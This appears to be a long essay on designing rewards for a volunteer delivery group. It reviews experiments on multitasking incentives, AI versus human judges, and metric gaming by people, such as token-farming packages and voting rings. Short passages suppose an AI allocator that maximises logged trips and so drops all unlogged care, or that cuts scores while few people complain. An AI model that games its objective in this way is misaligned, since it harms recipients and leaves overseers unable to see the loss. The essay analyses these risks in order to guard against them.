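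Nearly all of the effect came from workers on a fixed hourly wage. Their output rose by 29.0% and their defect rate by 97.0%, while workers already on piece rates produced only 3.7% more, with no significant change in defects. Volunteers are more like the hourly workers because they also earn nothing for doing one more task. The letter alone raised output by about 9% over the baseline without increasing defects, so working faster didn't necessarily lower quality. But each session lasted only about three days, and the workers knew the bonus was temporary, so the experiment can't show whether quality would have kept falling or whether managers would have noticed and stepped in.

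Whether anyone can see the unrewarded work seems to matter a good deal. Hong and colleagues note that an earlier experiment in one of the same factories found no loss of quality on tasks where managers could observe it. They also describe a study in which an academic journal paid its reviewers for meeting a deadline. The reviewers reported sooner, and their recommendations to the editor, who knew their names, were as good as before, but their anonymous comments to authors became slightly shorter. Hong and colleagues advise employers who can't reward every part of a job to observe the unrewarded parts anyway, and perhaps to publish what they find.

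Branch managers at a German retail bank divided a bonus pool among their staff based on their impressions, without figures for what each person sold. In 2003, the bank began giving managers in 23 branches figures for the profit each employee earned on each product, while more than 250 other branches carried on as before. Manthei and Sliwka (2018) analysed the results in *Multitasking and Subjective Performance Evaluations*.

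Overall profits rose by about 2%, and by more than 5% in the largest fifth of branches. Profits from investment products rose by roughly 18%, while those from loans, the bank's main business, hardly changed. Manthei and Sliwka suggest that busy managers had been watching loans and neglecting the smaller products, so staff had neglected them too. But in branches with six or fewer full-time staff, investment profits rose by almost 28%, loan profits fell by 2.75%, and total profits did not rise. Everyone in a small branch sold every product, so selling more investments left less time for loans, whereas larger branches could let people specialise.

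Some staff also seem to have held sales back until they counted. Staff made about 11% more customer appointments in the two months between the announcement and the start of measurement, but profits rose only once measurement began. In July, the first measured month, the previous month's appointments predicted sales unusually well.

The trial covered so few branches that the estimates are imprecise, and without data on individual bonuses Manthei and Sliwka could not check directly how managers judged people. Still, the bank's experience complicates the lesson from the factories, because it shows that better measurement can improve on unaided human judgement, especially in a large team. But profit covered nearly everything the bank wanted from its sales staff, and no figure covers as much of what a delivery group wants from its members.

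### Weakening the reward or separating the roles

A strong reward on a narrow score does harm, and in both models the best reward rate falls as the score leaves out more of what matters. But the worked example shows that even a small reward redirects members' time when they can easily swap one task for another, and it may look insulting as well. A flat reward avoids redirecting their time. The group could give everyone who takes part in a given month the same $20 towards travel, for $2,000 in all. Members would gain nothing by choosing a trip over a visit, but they would also have no new reason to do more of either.

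The group could compromise by paying each member for only the first 7 trips a month. A member who has made 7 then loses no pay by spending the next hour on care. If members already make 7 trips each, this would cost $1,400 and add nothing, so it suits a group in which many people make fewer. Holmström and Milgrom argue that restrictions can replace rewards where work is hard to measure, as when an office bans personal calls instead of paying for concentration. An allocator could likewise stop offering trips to a member who has already made plenty.

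In theory, separating the roles looks better. Holmström and Milgrom show that when an employer divides many small tasks between two equally able workers, one should take the tasks that are easiest to measure and the other the hardest. The employer can then offer strong rewards for the measurable work without causing anyone to neglect the rest. In the delivery group, 70 members could drive and 30 could visit, for 10 hours each, and the group would still provide 700 trips and 300 hours of care. A reward of $2 a trip, paid only to drivers, would raise trips to 840. If care is worth as much when fewer people provide it, the total value rises from $26,000 to $28,800, which makes this the only arrangement so far in which paying for trips is clearly worth the cost, here $1,680.

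The bank's larger branches offer some support for this, although the bank did not choose at random which branches had specialists. Some tasks can't be separated, which is a harder problem. Holmström and Milgrom acknowledge that a worker on piece rates may always be able to trade care for speed within a single task, as a driver does by hurrying away from the door. Volunteers may also enjoy mixing driving and visiting, or resent visiting unpaid when their friends earn money for driving. It makes sense to separate tasks that form a natural role, such as long visits or training newcomers, and to keep rewards low for drivers whose doorstep conversations still matter.

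### Scoring more of the work and judging the rest

The group could instead include care in the score. Under the alignment formula, even a rough weight on care helps a great deal. If trips and care are equally valuable but the score gives care half the weight of trips, *g* = (1, ½), the share of attainable surplus rises to 90%, from 50% when the score omits care.

This is less encouraging when tasks compete for members' time. If members don't mind swapping an hour of one task for an hour of the other, trips still pay better when care gets half credit, so members still stop providing care. Paying $2 for every hour of either task would solve this. Each member would give 12 hours and would again be willing to divide them as the group asked, say into 9 trips and 3 hours of care, worth $300. The bill would be $2,400, again ignoring crowding out. So when a group adds a task to the score, it should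 compare what members earn for an hour of each task, and whoever chooses the weights has to get those rates roughly right.

Adding measures can also make a score worse. Suppose the allocator gives full credit for trips and care but also for posting updates, which are worth nothing. With *f* = (1, 1, 0) and *g* = (1, 1, 1), the share is only two thirds, because members spend time on updates. A group should therefore add a measure because it would miss the work if members stopped doing it, not because the work is easy to count. Care is also much harder to verify than a delivery, so rewarding reported hours of care may produce more reports without more care.

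Employers usually rely on human judgement for work that is hard to count. In *Performance Measurement in Multi-Task Agencies*, Thiele compares an employer who buys further measures with one who has a supervisor develop them, and finds that using the supervisor is better when the free measure is sufficiently misaligned with value. Lincoln Electric, a manufacturer Gibbons cites, is well known for piece rates, but about half of a worker's pay there was a bonus based on a supervisor's view of qualities such as cooperation and dependability.

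In a delivery group, a coordinator would have the soft information that the log lacks, but could give each member little attention. A coordinator with 10 hours a month to assess 100 members has six minutes for each, and will probably notice whoever is most visible, much as the bank's managers noticed loans. It would be more realistic to ask the coordinator to look closely at a few members each month. These judgements could guide thanks, training or a change of role, but would be kept out of any pay formula.

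### What a language model can and cannot add

A language model could count care that never appeared in the log, without a coordinator having to read thousands of messages. It could find a message from a recipient's daughter thanking a driver for staying an hour, or a newcomer's remark about who had shown them the route. None of the experiments above tested whether this would remove the difficulty, so for now the answer has to rest on theory.

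If members carried on exactly as before, such a score would almost certainly be closer to value than a count of trips. But once rewards depend on it, members have a third thing to spend time on, which is producing text. Suppose that trips and care are equally valuable, that the model recognises both perfectly, and that an hour spent on write-ups adds *w* times as much to the score as an hour of care. Write-ups have no value of their own, so *f* = (1, 1, 0) and *g* = (1, 1, *w*), and the alignment formula gives a share of

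2 / (2 + *w*²)

If writing has no effect on the score (*w* = 0), the share is 100%. If an hour of writing counts as much as an hour of care (*w* = 1), the share is 67%. It falls to 50%, the same as counting trips alone, when *w* is about 1.4, and to 33% when *w* is 2. High values of *w* are easy to imagine, because a member can write a touching paragraph about a visit in two minutes or have another language model write it. Captions written for an AI grader raise the same problem. The loss would be greater if writing also took time away from care.

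The model can therefore narrow the gap or shift it from care that nobody logged to care that nobody described, depending on how easily members can influence what it reads. Messages that recipients wrote for their own reasons are safer than members' reports about themselves, at least until members start asking recipients to mention them. Some care will leave no text at all. A man who never writes messages may value his visits as much as anyone, but his visitor's score would not reflect that. A sensible first use would be to have the model look for work the score misses and report it to a coordinator, with no money attached. This would use the model's ability to read widely while giving members little reason to tailor their writing to it.

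### The allocator's own goal

The allocator's goal is also a measure, and it has the same flaw as the members' score. Under the worked example's assumptions, an allocator told to maximise logged trips within the $2,500 budget will set a reward of about $2.07 per trip. The group will get about 1,207 trips a month and no care, which is the best possible result by the allocator's measure. If the group has separated the roles, the same goal gives the allocator a reason to turn visitors into drivers.

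Holmström and Milgrom's flat wage works because people will do some unmeasured work anyway, out of interest or goodwill. An optimisation program gives no weight to anything its objective leaves out, so omissions from the score are a bigger problem with the allocator than with the members. A language-model agent may have learned in training to give some weight to lonely recipients, but a group would be unwise to depend on that while instructing it to maximise something else.

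Some of the same remedies apply here. The group can reduce the pressure to add trips by asking for at least 700 a month instead of as many as possible, and it can reserve 300 hours for care that the allocator may not reassign. It also needs a measure of care that the allocator isn't trying to raise. For example, a coordinator could telephone ten households at random each month, ask how the visits are going, and keep the answers out of both the members' scores and the allocator's goal.

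## Deciding whether an AI or a person judges the work

Software can count a volunteer's trips, but a person or an AI has to judge how well the volunteer did something, such as how patiently they showed a newcomer the route. An AI and a person may score the same work differently, and people may work differently depending on who they think will judge them. Several recent experiments have measured this second effect.

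### Cheap grading and its effect on captions

The main attraction of an AI judge is its low price. Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, had 208 people write 20 captions each for photographs of everyday scenes, then had ChatGPT and three graduate students grade every caption. ChatGPT's grades cost $11.67, plus a day of one researcher's time to write the script. The students took an average of 54 hours each and cost $6,480 in total. One student alone would have cost about 185 times as much as ChatGPT's grades. At those rates, grading a short report on each of the delivery group's 700 monthly trips would cost about $2 with an AI and about $363 with one person, who would need nine hours.

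But the choice of judge also changed the captions. Almog and colleagues told participants, at random, that either a graduate student or ChatGPT would judge them. They asked for captions that were interesting, effortful and accurate, and paid $1 for each one in the top 30% for its image among captions with the same judge. Because the share of winners was fixed, expecting a lenient judge made no difference.

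People writing for ChatGPT produced longer captions than people writing for a student (251 characters against 229) and spent less time on them (85 seconds against 94). They also pasted text into more of their captions (20.1% against 10.4%). Almog and colleagues treat pasting as a sign of outside help, often from a chatbot. Pasting accounts for the difference in speed. The gap in pasting may come from a fairly small number of people, since 26 participants pasted text into at least 18 of their 20 captions.

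The results on quality are harder to interpret. ChatGPT graded the captions written for it lower than those written for a person (6.05 against 6.32 out of 9), while the students graded them slightly higher (5.07 against 4.97). At equal length, both ChatGPT and the students preferred captions written for a person, by a small margin of 12% to 20% of a standard deviation. That comparison is less reliable than the raw one because the choice of judge affected the length. Someone who only wanted full descriptions might have been happy with the captions written for ChatGPT.

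People may use fewer outside tools when a person judges their work because they care what that person thinks of them. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), about 30% of workers asked the researchers not to mention their reliance on AI in the feedback on their work. Caption writers also said a high score would make them happier if it came from a person. A delivery group that has an AI grade members' reports should therefore expect longer reports and more reports written by chatbots.

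Changing the judge can also change which qualities raise the score. An extra 100 characters in a caption raised the grade students gave by about one point and the grade ChatGPT gave by half a point. Almog and colleagues suspect that participants kept their captions short for human judges because they wrongly expected these judges to prefer concise writing.

### Volunteers writing for a food bank

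Abel, Dawi and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to a volunteer group's situation, reported in *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks*. They asked 2,280 Americans in a paid online study whether they would also spend a few minutes helping a good cause. The 1,491 who agreed did so before learning what the cause was, and each then wrote a message encouraging people to donate to a local food bank. Some were told that a group of people would evaluate their message, and others that an AI algorithm would. Some could also earn one cent per evaluation point, up to $1, and $10 if their message was among the 20 best.

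| Average writing time | Human judges | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| No performance pay | 294 seconds | 287 seconds |
| Performance pay | 336 seconds | 313 seconds |

Pay raised writing time whether an AI or a person judged the work. With pay, people wrote for 23 seconds less when the judge was an AI, a borderline result. Without pay, the difference was 7 seconds and could easily be chance. Pay did not reduce donations or time spent on an optional extra task, so there was no sign of crowding out. However, these were strangers doing a single short task, and community members who have helped for years may react differently.

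The effect of AI evaluation differed between more and less committed volunteers, which is not visible in the averages. Abel and colleagues asked participants how strongly the government should prioritise food shortages over other social problems. Among those whose support was below the median, AI evaluation cut writing time by 36 seconds without pay and 40 seconds with it, or 12 to 14%. It had no detectable effect on those above the median. The researchers planned this comparison in advance, which makes it more credible than a pattern found by searching the data afterwards. The question also seems to have captured real concern for the cause, since people above the median gave 27% more of their bonus to the food bank.

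Less committed volunteers who were unpaid also spent 16% less time writing optional hashtags for the campaign when an AI judged their work. The drop in message quality was smaller. Human raters scored these volunteers' messages about 3.5 points lower out of 100 when the judge was an AI, and quality did not clearly fall when less committed volunteers were paid. Writing for longer improved a message only slightly, so the food bank probably lost less than the writing times suggest.

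Neither pay nor making the AI sound more human restored the lost effort. One unpaid group was told, truthfully, that the AI had been instructed to consider how sympathetic, emotionally impactful and relatable a message was. These volunteers were more likely to expect emotional stories to score well, so they had evidently taken in the description. Yet they did not rate the process as fairer or more effective than other volunteers with an AI judge did, and they did not spend longer writing. People who often used AI had more confidence in AI judges but did not work harder for them.

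People may put less effort into a message judged by an AI because they doubt it can recognize a good one. Volunteers rated the AI about one point lower than human judges, on a ten-point scale, for its ability to identify effective messages. When Abel and colleagues controlled for this belief, an effort loss of 41 seconds among less committed, unpaid volunteers shrank by about a quarter. Such calculations cannot prove causation, but they leave most of the loss unexplained. Some people may care less about impressing a machine, in which case a more accurate AI would solve only part of the problem.

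A week later, participants learned whether their message had scored above or below the median and could then write a campaign slogan for no reward. Among those who had not been offered performance pay, people who heard from an AI that they had done badly spent about 20% less time on the slogan than people who got the same news from human judges. This result was also borderline. After good news, the type of judge made no significant difference.

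An AI judge could also put off donors. Of the people who rated the messages, 30% said they would be less likely to give to an organisation that used AI to choose its appeals, and 3% said they would be more likely. The volunteers' actual donations were 4.5 to 6% lower with an AI judge, but that difference could be due to chance.

For the delivery group, even a small loss of effort could outweigh the time saved on grading. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of the 100 members are less committed and that they give 500 of the 1,000 monthly hours. An AI judge would save nine hours of grading, but if it led those members to cut their time by 2%, the group would lose ten hours of help. People who have given 10 hours a month for some time probably resemble the more committed volunteers, so the risk may be greater with newcomers.

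### Lower pay without protest

An AI judge may also give lower scores than a person would, and people may not object. Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, built a workplace in Minecraft, a video game about mining materials and making things from them. The 382 workers, who already played the game at varying levels of skill, spent three ten-minute rounds trying to make an iron pickaxe. After each round, a manager rated them as beginner, intermediate or advanced, which earned them nothing, 20 cents or 50 cents.

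The researchers randomly assigned each worker to one of four kinds of manager. The first was a skilled human player. The second was a human player who saw an AI's recommendation before deciding. The third was that same AI managing alone, using rules about how quickly a worker progressed towards the pickaxe, which were based on principles that people had defined. The fourth was a different AI, a decision tree trained on people's ratings of gameplay videos.

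| Manager | Ratings of "advanced" | Average pay per round | Fairness and motivation, compared with the human manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 46% | 29 cents | (baseline) |
| Human advised by the rule-based AI | 31% | 26 cents | No clear change |
| Rule-based AI | 1% | 18 cents | No clear change |
| Decision-tree AI | 1% | 11 cents | Both fell |

The finding in the title applies only to the rule-based AI, which cut wages by 40% without a measurable loss of motivation. The decision tree cut wages by 60%, and its workers felt less fairly treated and became less motivated. Dong and colleagues could not tell whether this was because the cut was deeper or because the decision tree judged people differently.

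Under a human manager, workers felt much less fairly treated when their rating was lower than the one they gave themselves. This reaction was weaker under the rule-based AI. Dong and colleagues suggest that people see an algorithm as impersonal and so don't take its low ratings as disrespect. When a human manager delivered ratings after seeing the same AI's advice, workers again reacted to the gap between that rating and their own.

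Another, simpler explanation for the lack of protest may be that many workers got the rating they expected. Before the task, 61% had rated themselves as intermediate, and the rule-based AI gave that rating 88% of the time. Human managers often gave higher ratings, but workers could not talk to each other, so they had no way of knowing this. The experiment could also have missed a small fall in motivation. Most of the workers were young men, and the job lasted 40 minutes.

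Even so, the result is a warning for anyone who relies on complaints to find out whether a scheme is fair. Organisers rarely have time to check every score, so they usually learn about a problem because someone is angry enough to tell them. In an invented example, the delivery group's organisers investigate the scoring whenever ten members complain in a month. If a coordinator unfairly marks down 40 members and half of them complain, the 20 complaints prompt an investigation. If an AI allocator does the same and only a fifth complain, the eight complaints are too few to prompt one, although the members have lost just as much.

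An allocator told to keep costs down would make this worse. Its records would show lower spending and few complaints, so harsher scoring would look like an improvement. Volunteers may also leave without explaining why, which a 40-minute experiment could not reveal. The group therefore needs to check the AI's scores against people's judgements of the same work, even when nobody complains.

### Minimum targets and fixed rules

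Another experiment also found that people reacted more calmly to an algorithm, but it found a hidden drawback too. In *Performance consequences of automated workplace control*, Dorner and Fellner-Röhling (2025) paid 244 people for each slider they moved to exactly the right point on a screen. Before each of five 90-second rounds, either a human manager or an algorithm decided whether to set a minimum number of sliders. Workers who missed it earned nothing for that round. The algorithm set a minimum at random half the time, but workers did not know how it decided.

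With a human manager, workers placed about 2.4 more sliders when they had a minimum than when they had none, against an overall average of about 28. With the algorithm, a minimum made no difference. Workers with a minimum did equally well under both, so the result doesn't show that people try harder for a human boss. The gap appeared because workers without a minimum placed fewer sliders under a human manager than under the algorithm. The difference between human and algorithmic control was borderline, and since the human managers chose when to set a minimum, those rounds may have differed in other ways.

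Workers said a minimum set by a human lowered their motivation from 4.0 to 3.4 on a five-point scale. They reported no such drop when the algorithm set it, which fits the muted reactions in the Minecraft workplace. But when workers could later entrust money to their manager, those who had faced a minimum were less likely to send any, whether a human or the algorithm had set it. People can therefore accept an algorithm's decision calmly and still trust the organisation less afterwards.

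Some reactions to AI judges may be reactions to fixed rules. *The impact of process automation on performance* (Strobel, 2025) studied an "automated" bonus that involved no AI. Each of 254 workers started with 120 points and chose how many to give up, and a manager received twice that number. A worker who gave up enough points earned a 120-point bonus. The manager set the required amount in advance in the automated version, and after seeing the worker's choice in the other version.

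Workers gave up about 11 points less in the automated version, even though they considered both versions about equally fair. They also expected managers to require about 11 points less when setting the requirement in advance, but the managers' actual requirements did not differ significantly. Workers therefore seem to have given up less at least partly because they misjudged the requirement. The experiment measured points given up rather than work on a job, and Strobel did not test whether telling workers the requirement would help. Still, a group that sees effort fall under an AI judge should check whether members know what is required before concluding that they dislike AI.

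### Feedback on routine work

AI evaluation looks better in some earlier studies of ordinary workplaces. *The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* (Tong, Jia and colleagues, 2021) analysed a month-long experiment with 265 new employees of a financial company, who phoned customers to collect overdue payments. An AI system transcribed some employees' calls, looked for mistakes and suggested better wording, while experienced managers did the same job for other employees. The company also told employees, at random, that their feedback came from either the AI or a manager, regardless of its real source.

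Employees who received the AI's feedback collected 12.9% more money than those who received feedback from managers. The AI's emails pointed out about 24 mistakes on average, compared with 11 in the managers' emails, and offered more suggestions for correcting each one. Employees who believed their feedback came from an AI collected 5.4% less than those who believed it came from a manager. The AI's better advice outweighed this reaction, so employees who knowingly received AI feedback still collected about 7% more than those who knowingly received a manager's.

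This feedback was probably easier to accept than a score that decides someone's pay, because it came with specific corrections and the managers involved had no say over promotion or dismissal. Tong and colleagues also found that telling employees the feedback came from an AI did less harm among those who had been at the company longer, and they suggest using AI for experienced staff and human managers for novices. But nobody in the experiment had worked there for more than seven months.

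*Perceived Fairness of Human Managers Compared with Artificial Intelligence* (Qin, Jia and colleagues, 2023) reports a field experiment in which an AI did structured evaluations based on large amounts of data. Employees considered the AI both fairer and more accurate than the average human manager. They also performed better under the AI, but the gap was smaller when they saw their human manager as fair. Being seen as fair narrowed the gap more than being accurate did.

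A third study found almost no difference between an AI and a person. In *Toward human-centered AI management*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2024) gave 504 online workers a personality test and offered a $1.30 bonus for taking it seriously, as judged by either an algorithm or a researcher. The type of judge had no detectable effect on how seriously people took the test, how motivated they felt or how fair they found the process. Even workers who were deliberately given the wrong verdict found it about equally unfair whether it came from the algorithm or the researcher. But in a separate survey of 488 people in the UK, 66% disapproved of replacing human managers with AI. People may dislike the idea of an AI manager more than actually having one. However, an unknown researcher is hardly more personal than an algorithm, so the experiment may not predict what would happen if an AI replaced a coordinator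 whom members know.

### The task, the human alternative and disclosure

These results conflict less when grouped by the kind of work. For routine calls and structured evaluations, AI judges did no harm or helped. For captions and fundraising messages, where good work is partly a matter of taste, people judged by AI put in less effort or wrote text of the same length but lower quality.

*When Algorithms Rate Performance* (Rilke and Sliwka, 2026) found that language models repeated the familiar patterns of human raters when there were no clear standards and the models rated people one at a time. When the models had objective but imperfect information about performance, they were substantially more accurate than human raters. They made fewer mistakes in using the information and were less likely to adjust a rating out of concern for the employee. They were also more accurate when they rated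 several people at once, so an AI that grades reports should probably compare several at a time.

The type of work does not fully explain how people react to an AI judge. An algorithm did no measurable harm when it judged whether people took a personality test seriously, although that judgment sounds subjective. One AI manager made workers feel unfairly treated even though progress towards their goal, an iron pickaxe, was easy to track. The two experiments in which people worked for a language-model judge both involved writing, so it is impossible to tell how far people were reacting to language models and how far to having a machine judge their writing.

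People's reactions also depend on whom the AI would replace. The food-bank volunteers gave human judges an average of 7.9 out of 10 for spotting an effective message, which left little room for an AI to do better. The employees in Qin and colleagues' experiment were comparing an AI with their average manager. Strobel describes a field experiment by Avery and colleagues in which AI recruitment increased the number of highly qualified women who applied for a job, perhaps because some of them expected a human recruiter to be biased. A delivery group whose coordinator is known to favour friends might therefore gain from an AI judge, while one with a trusted coordinator would probably lose something. Before deciding, organisers can ask members how much they trust the coordinator, ideally in an anonymous survey.

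The debt-collection experiment is a reason to use an AI openly only where its judgements are good enough to make up for people's reaction. Hiding the AI might avoid that reaction, but it would deceive the members, and if they found out, they would have reason to doubt every later message of thanks or criticism. Disclosure may be harder on newcomers. It did more damage among the newest callers, and the food-bank volunteers who put in less effort were those who cared less about the cause.

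The language models in these experiments are now old. Almog and colleagues used GPT-4o in November 2024, when it was OpenAI's most advanced model. Abel and colleagues used GPT-4, which dates from 2023, in mid-2025. The experiments don't establish how well current models would grade, or what they would charge. The findings on effort may be less dated, because people did the work before they saw any grades and could react only to the idea of an AI judge. People may find that idea more acceptable now that AI has improved, but trusting its accuracy more would probably restore only part of the lost effort. Better chatbots also make it more tempting to have one write the work.

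### A rule for dividing the judging

The evidence supports having an AI judge what members could check for themselves and a person they trust judge the rest. That person should also make any decision to withhold a reward or tell someone that their work is poor.

| Question | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Did the trip take place, and was it on time? | The AI, using the log |
| Do any messages mention care that the log missed? | The AI finds them and a coordinator reads them |
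| Was a volunteer patient with a lonely recipient? | A coordinator, if anyone needs to judge it at all |
| How is a newcomer getting on in the first month? | A coordinator |
| Should a member lose a reward? | A coordinator, after seeing the AI's evidence |

This keeps most of the savings. In an invented example, the AI checks all 700 trips and passes 40 cases to the coordinator, who spends six minutes on each. That takes the coordinator four hours a month, less than half the time needed to grade every report.

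The group should decide in advance which work the AI judges and which a person judges. According to UNSW BusinessThink's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?*, managers who are free to use or ignore an algorithm's rating tend to rely on it when it supports what they already wanted to do. Most would rather avoid giving a low rating, so they may ignore the algorithm's rating when it is low. A coordinator can guard against this by writing down their own judgement before looking at the AI's.

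The coordinator should also score 20 randomly chosen trips a month without seeing the AI's scores, which would take another two hours at the same pace. If members would earn much less under the AI's scores than under the coordinator's, the group should stop basing rewards on the AI's scores until someone finds out why, even if no member has complained.

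## Making fake and empty contributions unprofitable

No matter who judges the work, people may claim work they never did or do work only for the score. Friends who have cooked and driven together for years probably won't make many false claims, but a scheme that pays strangers can attract a lot of them.

### Moving work across a deadline

In many workplaces, people do real work but shift the period in which it is counted. A salesperson who earns a bonus for reaching a yearly quota has a reason to rush a deal through before the year ends or, if the quota is already out of reach, to save it for the next year. Oyer (1998), in *Fiscal Year Ends and Nonlinear Incentive Contracts*, found that manufacturers sell more at the end of their financial year, and less at the beginning, than in the middle, even after accounting for ordinary seasonal patterns. His earlier working paper, *The Effect of Sales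 Incentives on Business Seasonality* (1995), found that many industries also charged lower prices towards the end of the year. Some of the rise in sales may have come from extra effort.

Larkin (2014), in *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, studied a software company whose commission rates rose as a salesperson sold more. Salespeople agreed to much lower prices in quarters when closing a deal would raise their pay, which cost the company 6 to 8% of its revenue. The effect of quotas is also visible in company records. In data from 244 firms, Benson (2013), in *Do Agents Game Their Agents' Behavior?*, found that quotas were beaten by up to 5% nearly four times as often as they were missed by up to 5%.

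Officials have long tried to stop this kind of behaviour at American job-training centres. Under a 1982 law, centres earned extra funding mainly for the share of trainees who had a job on the day they officially left the programme, and the centres chose that day. Because some trainees in the previous programme had stayed enrolled for two or three years after their last contact with a centre, the Department of Labor told centres to end each trainee's enrolment within 90 days of their last training.

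Courty and Marschke (2003), in *Making Government Accountable*, describe how the centres used those 90 days. They immediately signed off trainees who had jobs, signed off others as soon as they found work, and left the rest until the last day. If centres had had to report on the day training ended, their employment rates would have been 20% lower on average. Centres also chose the year in which to report failures. A centre just above its target waited until the next year to sign off its unemployed trainees, while one far above its target, or too far below to reach it, signed them off straight away.

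The centres that did this most had the smallest gains in trainees' earnings. Courty and Marschke (2004), in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, concluded that it damaged the programme's real goal, and attributed the damage to tracking dates taking staff time away from training. Barnow and Smith, who surveyed the research on the programme, call the loss surprisingly large. They add that some centres also gamed the start date, by helping people look for work and enrolling them only once they had found it.

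In 1990 the department began checking employment three months after trainees left. Nine of the eleven administrators who answered a survey question about the change said that case managers then started tracking them until the check. Some centres offered childcare or pressed employers to keep a trainee on, and all of them stopped contact after the three months. The later check gave centres less control over the result and probably led to some real help, but it also delayed part of the gaming by three months.

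The delivery group's compromise of paying each member for only the first 7 trips a month would create a similar deadline. A hypothetical member who makes 9 trips in March and 5 in April would be paid for 12. By logging two of the March trips in April, the member would be paid for all 14 and gain $4. The group could remove this temptation by paying for the first 14 trips over two months, but a smaller temptation would then appear at the end of each two-month period.

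### Falsifying the record

Some people change the record itself. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt estimated that teachers or administrators seriously cheated on standardised tests, for example by altering pupils' answer sheets, in at least 4 to 5% of Chicago elementary classrooms each year.

Jacob and Levitt's method combined two signs of cheating. One was a large jump in a class's scores followed by an unusually small gain, or a fall, the next year. The other was a suspicious pattern of answers, such as many pupils giving the same block of answers to hard questions. Either sign can have an innocent explanation, but the two rarely appear together in honest classrooms. The school system then let Jacob and Levitt retest some classes under conditions that prevented cheating. Scores fell sharply in the suspected classes, while the others kept their gains.

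Teachers also cheated more when they had more to gain and when cheating was easier, much as an economist would expect. When the Chicago schools attached more importance to the tests in 1996, especially for low-achieving pupils, cheating rose sharply in low-achieving classrooms but not elsewhere. Cheating was less common in classrooms where two year groups took different tests at once, which made it harder to arrange, and in those where many pupils' scores didn't count towards the official results. Most teachers apparently did not cheat at all.

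### Empty packages and paid posts

Schools know who their teachers are, but an open online scheme may not know whom it is paying.

tea.xyz is a blockchain-based system meant to reward developers of open-source software. Programmers share much of this software as packages, which are bundles of code that other programs can reuse, and anyone can publish packages on npm, a registry for the JavaScript language. tea.xyz ranked packages with a formula that gave them credit when other packages depended on them. That is a reasonable sign of usefulness so long as programmers add a dependency only because they need the code.

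AWS's *Amazon Inspector detects over 150,000 malicious packages linked to token farming campaign* describes how people farmed tokens by publishing packages with copied code or almost no code. Each package included a file that linked it to a cryptocurrency wallet. Automated tools then produced more packages of the same kind, which listed one another as dependencies. If a formula simply counted dependents, ten empty packages that each listed the other nine would each appear to have nine users.

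The security company Sonatype had reported 15,000 of these packages in April 2024. On October 24, 2025, Amazon's researchers began using a new detection rule, and by November 12 they had found more than 150,000. They sent their findings to the Open Source Security Foundation, which gave each package a public identifier, usually within half an hour, so that others could block it. The packages contained no openly harmful code, but they took up npm's storage and made real software harder to find.

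A formula, not an AI, did the scoring in this case. AWS attributes the packages to automated publishing and does not say whether language models wrote any of the code. The researchers who detected the packages used AI alongside hand-written rules. AWS also does not report how much the publishers earned, so the flood of packages is better evidence that people expected to profit from fakes than that they actually profited.

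Kaito, a cryptocurrency company, used an AI system to rate people's posts about cryptocurrency on the social network X and award points called Yaps. Points moved authors up a leaderboard, and a high place could earn them digital tokens. On January 15, 2026, X cut off apps that rewarded people for posting. X's head of product, Nikita Bier, said these apps had produced a "tremendous amount of AI slop & reply spam", according to The Block's *Kaito token plummets after X revises API policies to ban InfoFi* (2026). Kaito then announced that it would close Yaps and its reward leaderboards.

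If Bier was right, Kaito's AI system was scoring posts that other models had written. Bier gave no figures, and the ban also covered other companies' apps, so it is hard to tell how much of the spam was due to Yaps. But Kaito's founder, Yu Hu, acknowledged that the problem had persisted even though the company had spent the previous year trying stricter eligibility, higher thresholds for the leaderboard, filters and different rewards. Hu partly blamed changes to X's algorithm and competing schemes with looser thresholds or none. A careful community can evidently have the same trouble if a less careful one nearby pays for the same kind of contribution.

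The packages and posts all existed, so an audit that checked only for that would have passed every one. Checking that a trip took place would likewise not be enough for the delivery group, because a member who carries two bags to the same house on separate trips has made both trips. The auditor also needs to ask the household whether it wanted two visits.

### Voting rings and coordinated log-offs

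A score that depends on other people's approval is open to collusion. On Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, users earn reputation points when others vote for their posts, and some have formed rings to vote for one another. To find these rings, Mazloomzadeh and colleagues, in *Reputation Gaming in Crowd Technical Knowledge Sharing*, searched for sudden jumps in reputation and for small groups whose members voted mostly among themselves. Stack Overflow had itself reduced the scores of about 60 to 80% of the users the researchers flagged. In the delivery group, the household's word is not always an independent check, because a driver and a friendly household could confirm imaginary trips and split the $2.

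Members can also change the allocator's prices without faking anything. *Hands on the Wheel* (Möhlmann and Zalmanson, 2017) describes Uber drivers who agreed to log off at the same time. The app registered a shortage of drivers and raised fares, and the drivers logged back in. An audit of any one driver's record would find nothing false, because the driver was offline.

If the delivery group's allocator raised the reward for every trip that members refused, they could learn to refuse until it was high enough. Fixing or capping the reward would prevent that. The organisers should still ask why members are refusing, since the group may be refusing simply because $2 is too little for the trip.

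### When faking stops paying

How much checking a scheme needs depends on what a fake costs and what the faker can lose. Let *r* be the reward for a contribution and *c* the cost of faking one. Let *p* be the chance that the group catches a given fake, and *F* what the faker loses on being caught, in addition to the reward. The faker always pays *c*, receives *r* with probability 1 − *p*, and loses *F* with probability *p*. The expected profit from a fake is therefore

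(1 − *p*)*r* − *pF* − *c*

This is zero or less, so that faking does not pay, when

*p* ≥ (*r* − *c*) / (*r* + *F*)

As an invented example, suppose the delivery group pays $2 for a logged trip with a short report. Writing a convincing false report by hand costs a member $1.50 in time and effort, while an AI can write one for a cent. If caught, a known member loses $10, for example in suspended rewards, but the owner of a throwaway account loses nothing.

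| How the fake is made (invented) | Loss on being caught | Detection rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| By hand, for $1.50 | $10 | 4% |
| With AI, for 1 cent | $10 | 17% |
| By hand, for $1.50 | Nothing | 25% |
| With AI, for 1 cent | Nothing | 99.5% |

When AI makes fake contributions easy to write, a group must catch fakes from known members at four times the previous rate to make them unprofitable. For throwaway accounts, it would have to catch almost every fake, which is practically impossible.

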